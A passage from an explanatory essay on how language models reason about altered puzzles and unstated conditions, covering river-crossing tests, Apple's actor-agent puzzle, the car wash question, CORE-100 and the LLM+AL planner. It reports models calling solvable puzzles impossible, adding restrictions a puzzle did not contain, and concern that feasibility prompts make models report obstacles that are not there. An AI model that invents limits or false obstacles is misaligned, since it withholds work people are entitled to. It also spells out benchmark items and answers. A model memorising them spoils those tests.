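Without Python, the models tested in May often broke the puzzle's rule against letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. Of 39 such violations, 35 came within the first three steps of a plan. o1-preview followed the rules better and correctly reported that three of the puzzles have no solution. But of the fourteen solvable puzzles, it solved only four and called five impossible, including the one with an oar on each bank.

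In all five of its successes with Python, ChatGPT-4 produced the same plan, which solves the original puzzle and happens to remain valid for four of the altered versions. When one missionary can walk on water, for example, seven steps are enough, but the program gave the usual eleven crossings. McCarthy meant his list of altered versions to expose this kind of program.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

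### Actors, agents and an impossible crossing

The best-known river-crossing test of language models came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles. In one, several actors and their agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three actor-agent pairs, and three people when there are more.

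The models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only eleven crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, but failed this shorter one. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples of larger river crossings in training.

The puzzle resembles missionaries and cannibals, with agents as the missionaries and actors as the cannibals, but its rule is stricter. Two missionaries are safe with any one cannibal, but two agents cannot be with a third agent's actor unless the third agent is there too. Any group that satisfies the actors' rule also satisfies the missionaries' rule, because if any agent is present, every actor there must have their own agent too, so the actors cannot outnumber the agents. A solver also has to keep track of individuals, so Amarel's three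 numbers are not enough. Each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible states instead of 32, still a trivial search for an ordinary program.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025) pointed out in reply that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. Apple's test had included such cases, which no model could have solved. A boat for two can take up to three pairs across, a boat for three up to five, and a boat for four any number. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same limits for the two smaller boats.

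*River Crossing Problems* (2018) had already shown that six or more missionaries and as many cannibals cannot cross in a boat for three. Because the actors' rule is stricter, any plan for Apple's pairs would also work for the same number of missionaries and cannibals. Apple's cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three therefore have no solution.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They argued that their main finding still held because the models mostly failed at three pairs, where a solution exists. This is a fair defense of the result for early 2025 models. The mistake also shows how easily people misjudge an elaboration. The experimenters changed one number and didn't notice that this made the puzzle impossible, much as McCarthy had misjudged the version of his own puzzle with a three-person boat.

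### The right answer to a different puzzle

Other researchers made famous puzzles easier to see whether models would still give the famous answer. In a well-known problem about rabbits, each pair produces another pair every month once it is mature, and the total follows the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A reasoning model treated this condition as trivial, reinterpreted it as temporary infertility, and gave the Fibonacci sequence. A model that did not write out its reasoning answered correctly.

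*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) includes a riddle about a dog that crosses a river without getting wet or using the bridge. The usual answer is that the river is frozen. In this version, the day is hot, it is raining heavily, and the dog does not get "a single fur wet". The model has to choose the more likely explanation, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The heat makes ice unlikely, and a bald dog has no fur to get wet.

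In McCarthy's terms, these are failures of nonmonotonic reasoning, but they do not show how common such failures are. The people who wrote the altered puzzles for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had instructions to choose puzzles that every model knew and to check that large models still gave the original answer to the altered version. Such a collection proves that the fault exists, but a high failure rate on it is partly a result of how the puzzles were selected.

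More recent models do better on at least one river puzzle. *GIM* (May 2026), a set of tests, alters the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle. A 60 kg traveler has a raft that can carry 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage weighs 1 kg, and a 1 kg dove provides 5 kg of lift when held. The usual puzzle takes seven crossings, but this one takes three. The traveler can hold the dove throughout, take the goat over, return, and then take the wolf and the cabbage. The last load weighs 60 + 10 + 1 + 1 − 5 = 67 kg.

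Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark averaged 0.796 out of 1 on this problem, with partial credit for incomplete answers. This is only one puzzle, but models that recited the answer to the original would probably not have scored so well.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a question that depends on an unstated condition spread on social media: if a car wash is 50 meters away, should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

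In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the question once and then ten more times. On the single run, 11 of the 53 chose driving. Over the ten runs, five models always chose driving (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4), fifteen sometimes did, and 33 never did. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving, which means that many people also miss the condition when they answer quickly.

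A logical theory handles the question easily. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026), from September 2026, works backwards from the goal that something washes the car:

1. Only a car wash can wash a car.
2. To wash the car, the car wash must be in the same place as the car.
3. The car is currently with its owner, not at the car wash.
4. Any successful plan must therefore move the car, so the owner should drive.

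This argument doesn't depend on the distance. Having the car at the car wash is a precondition of washing it there, and no saving in time or fuel can make up for its absence. But someone had to write the rule about location, which is easy to think of after hearing the question. An owner following the theory would still go to a closed car wash unless someone had added a rule about opening hours.

Language models appear to treat the condition differently. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined seven models whose publicly available weights let them measure how strongly each one favored walking. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop. A model that treated the car's presence as a precondition would favor driving to the car wash at every distance.

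The models' preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for the trip to the car wash as for the trip to get coffee. Needing the car at the car wash only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. For the car wash, six of the seven models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but only because it barely favored walking even for a coffee 10 meters away. The models treated the need for the car as one consideration among several, and a short enough distance could outweigh it.

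### When the condition does not apply

The result for GPT-OSS-120B suggests that a correct answer is weak evidence by itself. A model that always answered "drive" would pass the car wash test, but it would also give that answer for someone going 50 meters to buy a gift card there.

Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions called CORE-100. In each pair, a small edit removes the unstated condition and reverses the best answer. One edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They tested ten models, using the versions available in July 2026, and asked each question seven times. The table shows how often five of the models chose the answer that respects the condition:

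| | When the condition applied | When it did not | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) The best models scored close to the human raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used their ratings to select the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, so it would have scored perfectly on a test without the second half of each pair, where the condition is absent. In almost a fifth of those cases, it acted as if the condition applied.

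Conditions like the one in the car wash question, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The ten models respected them 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. GPT-5.4 respected them only 47% of the time. When asked about going across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models recommended driving in an average of 46% of their answers.

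Li and colleagues also told four models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. This is close to asking for the list that McCarthy said no one could complete. GPT-5.4 became about 5 percentage points more likely to act on conditions that did not apply, and hardly any better at taking account of those that did. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction in their main analysis gave a reliable improvement, and it was small. This may be because a model can always generate another condition, and needs a way to tell which ones matter in the given problem.

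### Knowing a condition without using it

The models usually know the relevant facts. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,145 tasks that are impossible for an unstated reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each task includes numbers that can lead the model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining to plan around it in 54.8% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. MiniMax-M2.7 was last with 8.8%. The scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues kept the tasks that had made a strong model fail.

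Some models identified the problem but went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 identified it in about 71% of the tasks, but declined in only 27% of all tasks and went ahead in 44%. Wu and colleagues took the cases in which four models had gone ahead despite identifying the problem, and asked each model about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly.

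This supports McCarthy's view that background knowledge is only part of what a reasoner needs. Unlike Mycin, which had no terms for what it left out, GLM-5.1 can represent the hole in the spoon and mention it, yet still calculate how many trips the water will take. Some of the terminal agents Singh and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check first whether a task is feasible considerably improved the scores of both models they tried it on. But all their tasks are impossible, so making the models more suspicious could only help their scores. A test modeled on the paired questions in CORE-100 would include feasible tasks too, to check whether the instruction makes models report obstacles that aren't there.

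### A planner that asks for the missing rules

A language model can also supply background knowledge to a logical planner and leave the search to it. Ishay and Lee built such a system, also called LLM+AL, using o1-preview. It works in five steps:

1. The model reads the puzzle and chooses a formal vocabulary for it.
2. It lists relevant knowledge in English, including facts the puzzle leaves out, such as that crossing the river changes the boat's location.
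3. It translates this knowledge into rules in an action language, a descendant of the ones Lee had used in 2005.
4. A separate reasoning program searches for a plan that follows from the rules.
5. The model looks at the result, tests the rules on simple questions of its own, and revises them if necessary.

In one of these tests, the model might use the reasoner to search for a crossing with too many people in the boat. If the reasoner finds one, a capacity rule is missing or wrong.

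The system solved 7 of the 17 puzzles without help, the same number as o1-preview alone. A person then corrected its rules for the other ten, making 3.1 corrections per puzzle on average, and the reasoner solved all of them. By contrast, Ishay and Lee gave ChatGPT-4 fifty rounds of corrections to its plans without success. A corrected rule stays corrected, but a model corrected in conversation may repeat the mistake in its next plan.

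The remaining errors are familiar from the qualification problem. Across these puzzles and thirteen others, the final programs had 25 faulty or missing rules. In 12 cases the model had left out a rule that the puzzle needed. For the leaking boat, it omitted the rule that someone must bail when two people are aboard. In five cases it added a restriction that the puzzle did not contain. When only one missionary and one cannibal could row, it barred the two rowers from sharing the boat, which made the puzzle impossible. The models in CORE-100 also missed some conditions and invented others.

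### What else an added sentence changes

McCarthy wanted irrelevant additions, such as the travelers' hats, to leave a plan intact. Language models can often ignore such additions. In CORE-100, adding an irrelevant remark about one clause long, such as that the couch has a light gray cover, changed the models' accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points on average.

Longer additions can do more damage. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a form that makes a model state the situation and the task before answering the car wash question. The model recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17, and in terms of the person in the other three. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials with this form. When the same question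 and form were used inside two longer sets of instructions, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one set and 6 of 20 with the other.

Models from late 2026 may be more reliable in this respect. In a benchmark by the programming site Real Python, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, both released that November, added an option to a program without making unrelated edits. However, this result comes from a single programming task, which tests whether a model leaves existing text alone rather than whether its conclusions stay the same.

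The only way to find out what an extra sentence changes in a language model's answers is to try it, and a good result with one wording does not guarantee a good result with another. A formal theory's conclusions, however, depend only on its sentences and the rules of the logic, so a program can work out exactly which conclusions an added sentence cancels. Lee could prove that six missionaries and six cannibals would never get across, while o1-preview was wrong five of the eight times it called a puzzle impossible.

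The guarantee covers what follows from a sentence, but not whether the sentence is true or means what its author intended. The reasoner in LLM+AL correctly applied the rule that kept the two rowers apart, but the rule was wrong. To see this, someone had to compare the rule with the English puzzle, which requires the same background knowledge that the logic was supposed to capture.
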